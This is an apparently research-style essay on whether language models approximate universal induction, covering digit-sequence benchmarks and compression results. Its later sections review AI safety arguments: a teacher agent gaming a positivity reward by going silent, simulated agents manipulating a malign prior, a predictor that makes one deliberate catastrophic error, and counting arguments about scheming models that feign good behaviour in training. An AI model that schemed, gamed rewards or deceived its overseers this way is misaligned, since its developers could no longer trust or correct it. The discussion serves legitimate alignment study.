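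Wyeth tried to falsify the idea that language models approximate universal induction. GPT-2's results did not falsify it, but he did not regard them as confirmation. The project took a week, and the transformer he trained himself is a weak baseline because he trained it for only 52,000 steps, about a tenth as long as the original networks. He concluded that the models might be approximating universal induction or might be doing something else that happens to work on these sequences.

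The models could have done well simply by continuing repeated patterns, as they may have learned to do from text. Random programs mostly print simple strings, and most of the sequences in this test were short, so a model with this skill would do well on them. It would also beat a Markov model whenever the repeating block was longer than the Markov model's memory. The average loss cannot distinguish this skill from a more general ability. By Li and Teng's argument, a model could also have a good average loss while failing completely on the less common programs.

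### What the training objective can and cannot settle

Wan and Mei tried to answer the question with a proof. For a text $x$, they construct programs that output $x$ and consist mainly of a random seed and the compressed code for $x$ under the trained model. Let $\overline{M}(x)$ be the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over these programs, where $\ell$ is a program's length. This sum never exceeds the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$, but rises towards $M(x)$ as training lowers the loss.

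$\overline{M}(x)$ can rise towards $M(x)$ and still remain far below it. Suppose a 10-bit program prints a sequence of 1,000 symbols, so that $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-10}$. If a model has a loss of one bit per symbol, $\overline{M}(x)$ is about $2^{-1000}$. Reducing the loss to 0.9 bits per symbol multiplies $\overline{M}(x)$ by $2^{100}$, but it is still smaller than $M(x)$ by a factor of at least $2^{890}$.

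In their second theorem, which concerns the next token, they divide $\overline{M}(xa)$ by $\overline{M}(x)$, as universal induction does with $M$. The seeds contribute the same factor to both quantities, so it cancels. This leaves the difference between two code lengths, which depends on the model's loss on $a$. After rescaling, the ratio is the model's probability for $a$. The same calculation would work for a terrible model, so the theorem links a model to $M$ only if $\overline{M}$ is already close to $M$. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's paper states this assumption explicitly.

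A smaller problem is that Wan and Mei's estimate adds two bits of coding overhead for every token. As a result, $\overline{M}$ would shrink rapidly along an endless run of zeros even for a model that predicted every zero with certainty, while $M$ would not. Standard arithmetic coding needs only a fixed overhead for a whole sequence, so this problem could be fixed.

Zenil and colleagues reply that the log loss only rewards fitting the training source. If developers filter the text or duplicate parts of it, the network fits the altered distribution. Using more computation on the same objective brings the network closer to that distribution. They consider this argument compatible with Wan and Mei's construction, which adds the programs from outside. They reject only the stronger claim that lowering the loss is enough to produce universal induction.

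Their reply is right about the objective, but it does not show that text-trained models fail to perform universal induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the same log loss on data from a different source, which made $M$ the target. With human text the target is $\mu$, and on sequences that a finite corpus does not cover, the predictions depend partly on the network's inductive bias. Neither argument establishes what that bias is, so researchers have to measure how text-trained models behave.

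Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the difference between low loss and correct extrapolation. They chose 48 targets from 11,250 simple rules for generating bits, showed each predictor the first 16 bits of a sequence, and scored its predictions of the next 64. One of the predictors was context-tree weighting, which averages over many Markov models.

| Predictor | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Log loss on the next bit |
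|---|---|---|
| **Small transformer** | 54.4% | 6.89 |
| **Context-tree weighting** | 53.8% | 0.81 |
| **Programs weighted by length** | 65.4% | 1.81 |
| **Programs weighted equally** | 74.8% | 0.70 |

Context-tree weighting had a much lower loss than the transformer but extrapolated no better. The best method averaged over all the rules that fitted the first 16 bits. It did better with equal weights than with weights that favored short programs, so its advantage came from having the right list of candidate rules rather than from a preference for simplicity. The transformer had trained only on the same 16 bits, so we can infer little from this experiment about a model trained on a large part of the internet.

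### Measurements on 26 language models

Zenil and colleagues report measurements from a companion study in which they tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, including base models and models with further training. To have an exact standard of comparison, they replaced the set of all programs with a list of 177,591 programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

The list contains every constant sequence, every repeating block of two to five digits, and every rule that computes the next digit from the last one or two. A program's length depends on how many digits it takes to specify. "Print 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits and gets about a tenth of the total weight. A rule based on the last two digits, like the one in the Fibonacci example, takes 20.43 bits and gets less than a millionth. The 177,147 rules of this kind make up nearly the whole list. The researchers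 could calculate the weighted mixture's predictions exactly.

The researchers compared each language model with a much simpler predictor, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which uses only how often each digit has occurred so far. It resembles Laplace's rule but starts each digit's count at one half instead of one. By the dominance argument, a mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 0.10 loses at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits more than the code on any sequence. The researchers built such a mixture, and the largest difference they measured was 3.316 bits.

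None of the language models did as well. On its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model lost 4.5 bits more than the KT code, the median model 36.5 bits more, and the worst model 128 bits more. A predictor that learns nothing and always gives each digit a probability of 1/3 would lose at most 32.4 bits more than the KT code on any such sequence, so at least half of the models had a worse worst case. To fall that far behind, a model must repeatedly give very low probability to the next digit. The same models may still have predicted other sequences well.

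The 3.32-bit bound is also stricter than any that universal induction guarantees. It follows from the researchers' choice of 0.10 as the weight of the KT code. In the universal mixture $M$, the guaranteed weight depends on the length of a program that implements the code. If that program takes 60 bits, $M$ could fall 60 bits behind and still meet the guarantee, and the median model fell behind by less than that. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could stay within a larger constant than theirs.

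What universal induction does rule out is a shortfall that grows forever. The researchers therefore followed six models over 256 digits. Between the 96th and the 256th digit, the largest shortfalls of three models stayed roughly constant:

- 6.7 to 8.3 bits for a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family
- 7.2 to 7.7 bits for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model
- 12.0 to 13.1 bits for a 14-billion-parameter base model from Mistral's Ministral family

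The worst sequence for these three consisted of random digits. The shortfalls of the other three models kept growing, roughly as $n^{0.26}$ to $n^{0.59}$ after $n$ digits. If this continued indefinitely, their total loss would exceed that of $M$ by more than any constant, although the excess per digit would shrink towards zero. A sequence of 256 digits is too short to tell whether the growth would stop.

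#### A mixture test that universal induction would fail

The researchers also tested whether *any* weighted mixture of the programs on their list could produce each model's predictions. They tested each model with several sets of prompts, for 91 cases in total, and rejected this hypothesis in 80. In the other 11, the probabilities the servers returned for identical prompts varied too much for the test to detect a difference.

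The test covers only support, meaning which continuations get any probability at all. Every program on the list is deterministic, and after 010101 all those still possible print 0 next, so every mixture of them gives zero probability to 1 and 2. A language model's softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability. Neither does $M$, because it includes programs that print 010101 and then something else. Universal induction would therefore fail this test too, so failing it is not strong evidence that a language model doesn't perform universal induction. Zenil and colleagues note that any predictor not confined to their list must fail it.

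#### Digits that look like text

The models received bare digits at the start of a document, with no explanation that only 0, 1 and 2 would appear. The researchers discarded the probability each model gave to all other tokens and rescaled the remaining three probabilities. For one model, the discarded share reached 83%.

After a few digits, a predictor trained on text might reasonably expect something other than the three digits used in the sequence, such as a comma, a line break or a 3. A human-data prior predicts this, but rescaling the probabilities to cover only the three digits removes it from the results. Rescaling also makes the losses look smaller. When a model gives the three digits only 17% of its probability, its real loss on the next digit is 2.6 bits higher than its rescaled loss. A universal inductor that had read human text might also expect a comma at first, but it would soon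 learn from the prompt that the sequence contains only those three digits. It would be useful to measure how quickly the probability given to other tokens falls as the sequence gets longer.

This problem also affects the most favorable results. The three models whose shortfalls stopped growing assigned the most probability to other tokens, so the rescaling might partly explain their apparent stability.

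Zenil and colleagues also measured how each model's losses varied with the length of the program behind a sequence, and reported no effect of model size in either direction. On their scale, 0 matches the mixture that favors short programs and 1 matches the KT code. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family seemed to come closer to universal induction, with the score falling from 1.42 for the smallest to 0.08 for the largest. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the score rose from 0.70 to 1.63. When the researchers repeated some of the measurements with a space after each digit, most of the improvement in the Qwen models disappeared, and the score of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model changed from 2.47 to −1.74.

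A very short instruction can insert a space after every digit, so adding spaces could raise the total loss of universal induction by only a small constant. A text-trained model may associate spaced and unspaced digits with quite different kinds of document. The sensitivity to spacing therefore fits a human-data prior better than universal induction, although a small constant can still matter on sequences this short.

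Further training made little difference in the two families where the researchers could isolate its effect. The base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the Ministral model scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11. But every model had to predict each digit immediately, and might find more rules if it could first write out its reasoning or write and run a program. These results therefore apply to the direct predictions of small and medium-sized models.

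### Compressing images and sound

Better-known evidence for a general ability comes from data other than text. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a 2023 study in which Delétang and colleagues used language models with arithmetic coding to compress pictures and recorded speech. The models had been trained only on text, and their weights stayed fixed. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC.

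These figures exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test used one gigabyte of data, so counting the model would make the compressed output far larger than the original. The uncorrected figures are appropriate for testing whether the model approximates universal induction *conditioned on* its training text, because what it learned from that text then counts as background knowledge. They are not evidence that the model would approximate $M$ well without that background.

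Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2025) later found a limit to this kind of transfer, according to the same review. They trained much smaller transformers, with up to 20 million parameters, and counted the model's size as part of the compressed size. These networks beat standard compressors on the kinds of data they had trained on. A network trained on text and photographs could also compress photographs from a different collection, but it did poorly on sound. The ability to compress an entirely new kind of data must therefore appear between 20 million parameters and the billions in the models that Delétang and colleagues tested, or depend on the larger and more varied text those models were trained on. The review does not establish which explanation is correct.

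Good compression of sound is unsurprising under a human-data prior, unless that prior is taken to mean that the model has learned only which strings people write. Neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, and neighboring audio samples usually have similar values. A model that had learned from tables and lists of numbers to expect values close to recent ones could use that rule to compress photographs and recordings. Such a rule could come from the training text, the architecture or both, and it would not require a search over programs.

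Zenil and colleagues make a related objection to using compression as evidence. Ordinary compressors shrink data by detecting repetition and uneven frequencies, and no one concludes that they perform universal induction. Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that have similar statistical regularities but whose shortest programs differ greatly in length. The binary digits of the square root of a large, arbitrarily chosen number would be an extreme case. An ordinary compressor cannot compress them, and they are unlikely to appear in any training text, yet a short program prints them. But no current network could be expected to calculate them within a single prediction, so a fair test would need a rule that is equally hard to detect but needs much less computation.

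## Safety arguments that depend on which prior is meant

Many AI safety arguments concern situations that no training text covers, such as a model's first real chance to switch off its own monitoring. The text distribution contains no frequencies for these situations, so every prediction about them relies on an inductive bias, even when the argument mentions only the data.

### Trained on human text, so human-like

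People often argue that a model trained on human text will behave as a person would in new situations. *The persona selection model* develops this idea by treating each example in later training as evidence about which character the network should play.

This explains some surprising results. Models trained to write insecure code start expressing a wish to harm people, because writing such code fits a malicious programmer better than a helpful one. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice. In another test, researchers wrote the start of a thought in which Claude Opus 4 was hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Later training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal. Anthropic's shorter account, *Persona selection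 model*, describes human-like behavior as the default and adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

These results are good evidence that networks apply categories from human text to prompts outside their training data, which requires a suitable inductive bias as well as suitable text. But the prompts were conversations and requests for code, which people often write. The longer post leaves open whether a model could have goals of its own beyond those of the character. One commenter on *The persona selection model* prefers an account in which large-scale reinforcement learning distorts the existing character rather than switching the model to another. A human-like model also may not be safe, since people can be malicious.

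### An imitator after an unprecedented event

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that limits how far the argument from human text can go. The theorem concerns a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a higher score, or reward, but the reward only roughly reflects what developers want, so the highest scores may come from bad behavior. Developers therefore penalize the new policy $\pi$ (the adjusted model's rule for choosing actions) for departing from the base model $\xi$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)$, an average over the actions that $\pi$ chooses.

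If $\xi$ matched trustworthy people exactly, even in new situations, this would be a strong safeguard. An action that those people never take would have probability zero, and any policy that sometimes took it would have an infinite penalty. But $\xi$ is only an imitation. If it gives such an action a probability of 1/1000, its loss when predicting what people do rises by just 0.0014 bits, and a policy that takes the action one time in a thousand has no penalty.

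The theorem shows how bad this can get when $\xi$ is universal induction conditioned on a record of human actions. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before and now happens for the first time. Let $U$ be the reward function, $h$ the history so far, and $v$ any target below the highest expected reward, as judged by $\xi$'s own forecasts of the environment. Then some policy $\pi$ beats the target with a total penalty, in bits, of

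$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < K(E) + K(U) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d.$$

The first term is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and the second is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward. The third accounts for a number that the search for a good policy needs as input. The constant $d$ is small. The formula does not include the amount of training data.

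To prove this, we take any program that predicts people and add an instruction: once $E$ has happened, search for a policy that beats $v$ and predict its actions. This adds $\Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is at most the sum in the formula. The original and modified programs assign the same probability to every action until $E$ happens, so earlier data cannot change their relative weights. If we modify every program in the mixture, the modified programs together keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. After $E$, $\xi$ therefore gives the high-reward behavior at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it, even if no person would behave that way.

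Suppose $\Delta$ is 60 bits. Each original program then has $2^{60}$ times the weight of its modified version, so sampling from the imitator would produce the modified behavior only about once in $10^18$ tries. The theorem therefore does not predict that a base model will act strangely by itself. The danger comes from optimization, because a policy that always follows the strange behavior has a total penalty of at most 60 bits, however long it continues. Over 10,000 later actions, that averages at most 0.006 bits per action.

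More data of the old kind helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred. The simplest thing that has never happened to a person takes longer to describe at age forty than in the second month of life. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers could therefore relax the penalty only extremely slowly as the corpus grew.

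#### A teacher who stops talking

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, the base model played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They capped the agent's total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

With the larger budget, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave a dependable reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the base model also predicted continued silence. With the smaller budget, the agent gave empty replies only part of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the smaller-budget agent in about 85% of cases and over the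 larger-budget agent in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that so large a share of real conversations contain a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not measure the frequency. A learned tendency to continue repeated patterns would also be enough to explain the result, without universal induction. The experiment is good evidence that optimization can amplify simple behavior from a base model with little total divergence from that model. It does not test what happens after an unprecedented event, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not verify their assumption that the best-scoring policies are generally simple.

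#### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which describes an imitator that keeps a list of plausible models of the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose. Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator then picks A with probability 0.4, picks B with probability 0.3, and asks the person with probability 0.3.

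As long as the true model is among the imitator's candidate models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person, so the original safeguard works. In a toy simulation, an imitator with about half a million candidate models chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help in about 487 of 32,768 time steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

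Imitating a real person this way would be much harder. A model stays on the list if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than the true model's starting weight. If a program for a person's behavior takes a billion bits, $\alpha$ must be below $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and a version with a 60-bit modification would easily stay on the list. The imitator might then have to ask for help after nearly every new event. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so requests eventually become rare, but that sum can still be enormous. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the method efficiently for large models.

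*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into the reward model instead. Policies trained on this model performed better without the divergence penalty than with it, although they ended up far from the base model. A reward model that is pessimistic about the right things therefore makes the penalty less necessary, but it does not make the penalty more reliable after a new event.

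### Hypotheses with agents in them

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that it gives some weight to hypotheses containing agents who want to manipulate whoever uses the prior. In his argument, the strange behavior arises inside a simple program without being written in, whereas the modified programs in the previous theorem had to contain instructions for it.

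A short program can simulate an entire universe in which intelligent life might evolve. Its inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere use universal induction to make important decisions. They could then simulate those people's observations accurately up to a decisive moment, then change what comes next. As Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, if the simplest way to predict a person's observations is to simulate such a universe, its inhabitants control part of the prediction.

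*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies this to a predictor of human writing. In its example, a person will think in a sealed room for a year and then write down some conclusions, and others want to act on a forecast of them before the year ends. A hypothesis that gives a false forecast loses weight only when the real text arrives, which may be too late.

This requires the universal prior to give such hypotheses a significant share of the weight. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why it might. A direct hypothesis about our observations has to specify the laws of physics and then where in the universe the observations come from. The universal prior does not inherently favor a decision maker over the inside of a star as their source, so specifying the location takes extra bits. Simulators would only be interested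 in decision makers, so the indirect hypothesis can specify much of the location with few bits. If the direct program took 800 bits and the indirect one 810, the indirect one would have about a thousandth of the direct one's weight, and the ratio would stay the same until their predictions diverged.

The argument also requires the other universe to be simple and life to evolve there fairly quickly. The inhabitants need huge computing resources, a strong wish to influence other universes, and perhaps a way to coordinate with other simulators. nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a computable program cannot calculate what it predicts. They might still reason about it approximately, but having only an approximation makes accurate manipulation harder. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw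 in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks universal induction is not essential to the argument. If so, replacing the universal prior with another broad prior would not be enough to avoid the problem.

#### With a large corpus and limited computation

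Conditioning on a corpus does not remove these hypotheses if they predict the text, but it makes predictive accuracy matter more than program length. Over 10 trillion tokens, an advantage of 0.001 bits per token adds up to 10 billion bits, far more than a difference of a few hundred bits in program length. A simulated world full of excellent forecasters would therefore benefit as much as a direct hypothesis with the same accuracy.

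Limited computation is a much greater obstacle. A language model uses a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it cannot simulate the evolution of life in another universe before predicting the next word. The original version of the argument therefore does not apply to it.

Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether a weaker version does. One proposed universal induction restricted to programs with limited length and running time. Its total loss would still exceed that of any predictor $P$ within those limits by at most about $K(P)$ bits. Another replied that the best program under such a limit might be an efficient predictor with goals of its own, which could predict well for years and then make one deliberate error. If the bound were a million bits, a predictor could give the truth a probability of one in a million at a crucial moment and lose only about 20 bits. The second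 commenter offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds could exclude this.

The first commenter's better argument was that a program containing a general learning method, which in turn runs the right predictor, is almost never the shortest way to write that predictor. The other replied that a learning method can easily be shorter than a description of a moderately complex world. Language models do acquire a learning method during training, as in-context learning shows, but a learning method does not need goals. Whether training tends to produce one with goals depends on the network's inductive bias, and we can learn very little about that bias from how the universal prior treats distant simulators.

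### Counting the goals that training could produce

Counting arguments directly address which goals a model will have. In their general form, as given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, there are many more Xs than Ys in some space, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith considers such an argument in his report on scheming, which is when a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The argument is that good behavior in training would serve a huge variety of goals, while a model that is not scheming must have benign ones, so more of the possible models are schemers.

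Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning. They argue that it would also predict that neural networks cannot generalize, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new examples than succeed. Networks do generalize, so counting possible outcomes cannot be enough to predict what training will produce. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could not have found working proteins because nearly all amino acid sequences are useless. That claim fails because evolution does not draw sequences at random, and the same is true of how training arrives at functions.

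This defeats any argument that gives every function or every goal the same probability. As the experiments with randomly drawn weights showed, even a network that nobody has trained by gradient descent does much better on new images than a uniform choice of functions would. But a count can use better weights. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, defends a version in which the simplicity of each kind of model matters as well as the number of goals. The odds of scheming are then

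$$\frac{P(\text{schemer} \mid D)}{P(\text{non-schemer} \mid D)} = \frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{schemers}} P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{others}} P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}.$$

Suppose there are a million scheming hypotheses for each benign one, all of them fit the training data $D$ equally well, and each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. If a schemer takes 10 more bits to describe than a benign model, the odds are nearly 1,000 to 1 in favor of scheming. If it takes 30 more bits, they are about 1,000 to 1 against. Nobody knows the difference in description length for a neural network, or whether training weights hypotheses in this way, so we can infer almost nothing about the odds of scheming from the number of scheming hypotheses alone.

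Successful generalization on ordinary tasks does not prove that a model is safe either. Engineers could choose methods that avoid overfitting because they could see the errors on held-out examples. A competent schemer would pass those tests, so the results would not have led engineers to avoid methods that produce schemers. This limitation of the tests does not make scheming probable.

Text frequencies alone cannot show whether training will produce a schemer or a benign model, because both might assign the same probability to every sentence in the corpus. But if a model schemes because it has read many stories about deceptive AIs and is playing one, changing the stories should change how often it plays that role. *The persona selection model* therefore recommends adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. Developers could include accounts of AI systems that had many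 chances to misbehave after deployment and never did, which would count as evidence against characters that only pretend to be benign for a while.

But if a network could acquire goals that don't come from any character in the text, the new stories might not change those goals. The argument from characters and the argument from counting therefore lead to different predictions about how much improving the training data would help, and each relies on an assumption about inductive bias that current evidence does not establish.

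### Replacing the network's prior with human judgment

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed letting people supply the missing bias. Developers who have a set $D$ of questions with known answers, and want answers to a different set $D^*$, would normally train a network on $D$ and use it on $D^*$. The network's answers would then depend on a prior such as a preference for small weights or for functions that gradient descent finds easily. Christiano calls this kind of prior somewhat strange, and no thoughtful person would reason from it.

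In a simple version of his alternative, a person reads a few pages of background assumptions, $Z$, and judges how plausible they are. The person also answers questions while taking $Z$ as given, and a network $f$ learns to imitate those answers. Developers then search for the assumptions that maximize

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z).$$

The first term is the person's judgment of $Z$, and the second measures how well the person's answers under $Z$ match the known ones.

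In the earlier example, the data contained a yes-or-no question only in English. Under one version of $Z$, the language makes no difference, and under another, Welsh answers are unrelated to English ones. Both predict the 1,000 English answers equally well. If a person considers the first version 20 times as plausible as the second, it scores 4.3 bits better, and the forecast for Welsh follows from that judgment rather than from the network's architecture. The network $f$ trains on the person's answers to random questions from both $D$ and $D^*$, so it never has to generalize from one set to the other.

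Commenters found a limit to this. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that trains on $N$ answers and then gives $10N$ more, with a $1/(10N)$ chance each time that the answer is catastrophic. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. Christiano accepted that random sampling only guarantees good average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution. Another commenter noted that two architectures trained on the same human answers would still differ slightly, so some of the network's own bias remains. When someone later asked whether slightly altered pictures could still fool an image classifier trained this way, he said yes.

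The simple version also limits forecasts to what a person can work out from a few pages. To remove this limit, Christiano suggested letting $Z$ grow to the size of a library and having a second network represent it. People would judge $Z$ with the help of other models, for example by watching two of them debate what it implies and cite short passages from it. The debates would have to favor sound conclusions even when nobody can read most of the evidence.

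He later became less optimistic about such enormous texts. To compete with an ordinary network, $Z$ would have to contain roughly what that network had learned, and might look much like its weights. He worried that the proposal might only restate the original problem. A commenter on *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggested that the approach could be safe if researchers could draw out what a model knows and restrict it to acting on knowledge that people can interpret, which would be hard to do.

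#### Learning people's mistakes

Asking people for their judgments avoids the reporting bias of ordinary text. But a system trained to match people's answers can also learn their errors, whichever prior it starts with.

Suppose people label a million photographs as showing a dog or not, and 1% of the labels are wrong because people mistake one breed of wolf for dogs. A program that encodes the correct rule and treats the errors as random noise loses about 0.081 bits per label, or 81,000 bits in total. If a 5,000-bit description of the mistake predicts almost every wrong label, universal induction will soon give more weight to the program that makes the same mistake as people. A stronger bias toward short programs would only delay this, because the savings grow with the number of labels while the description's length stays fixed.

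Christiano's method has some protection against such errors when $D$ contains real outcomes, such as genetic tests of the animals. A false assumption in $Z$ then leads to poor predictions, and a better one can replace it even if people initially thought it less plausible. If $D$ contains only people's opinions, the search favors assumptions that reproduce those opinions. And if the outcomes in $D$ don't test an assumption that matters in $D^*$, the forecasts for $D^*$ will be only as good as the human judgment behind them.
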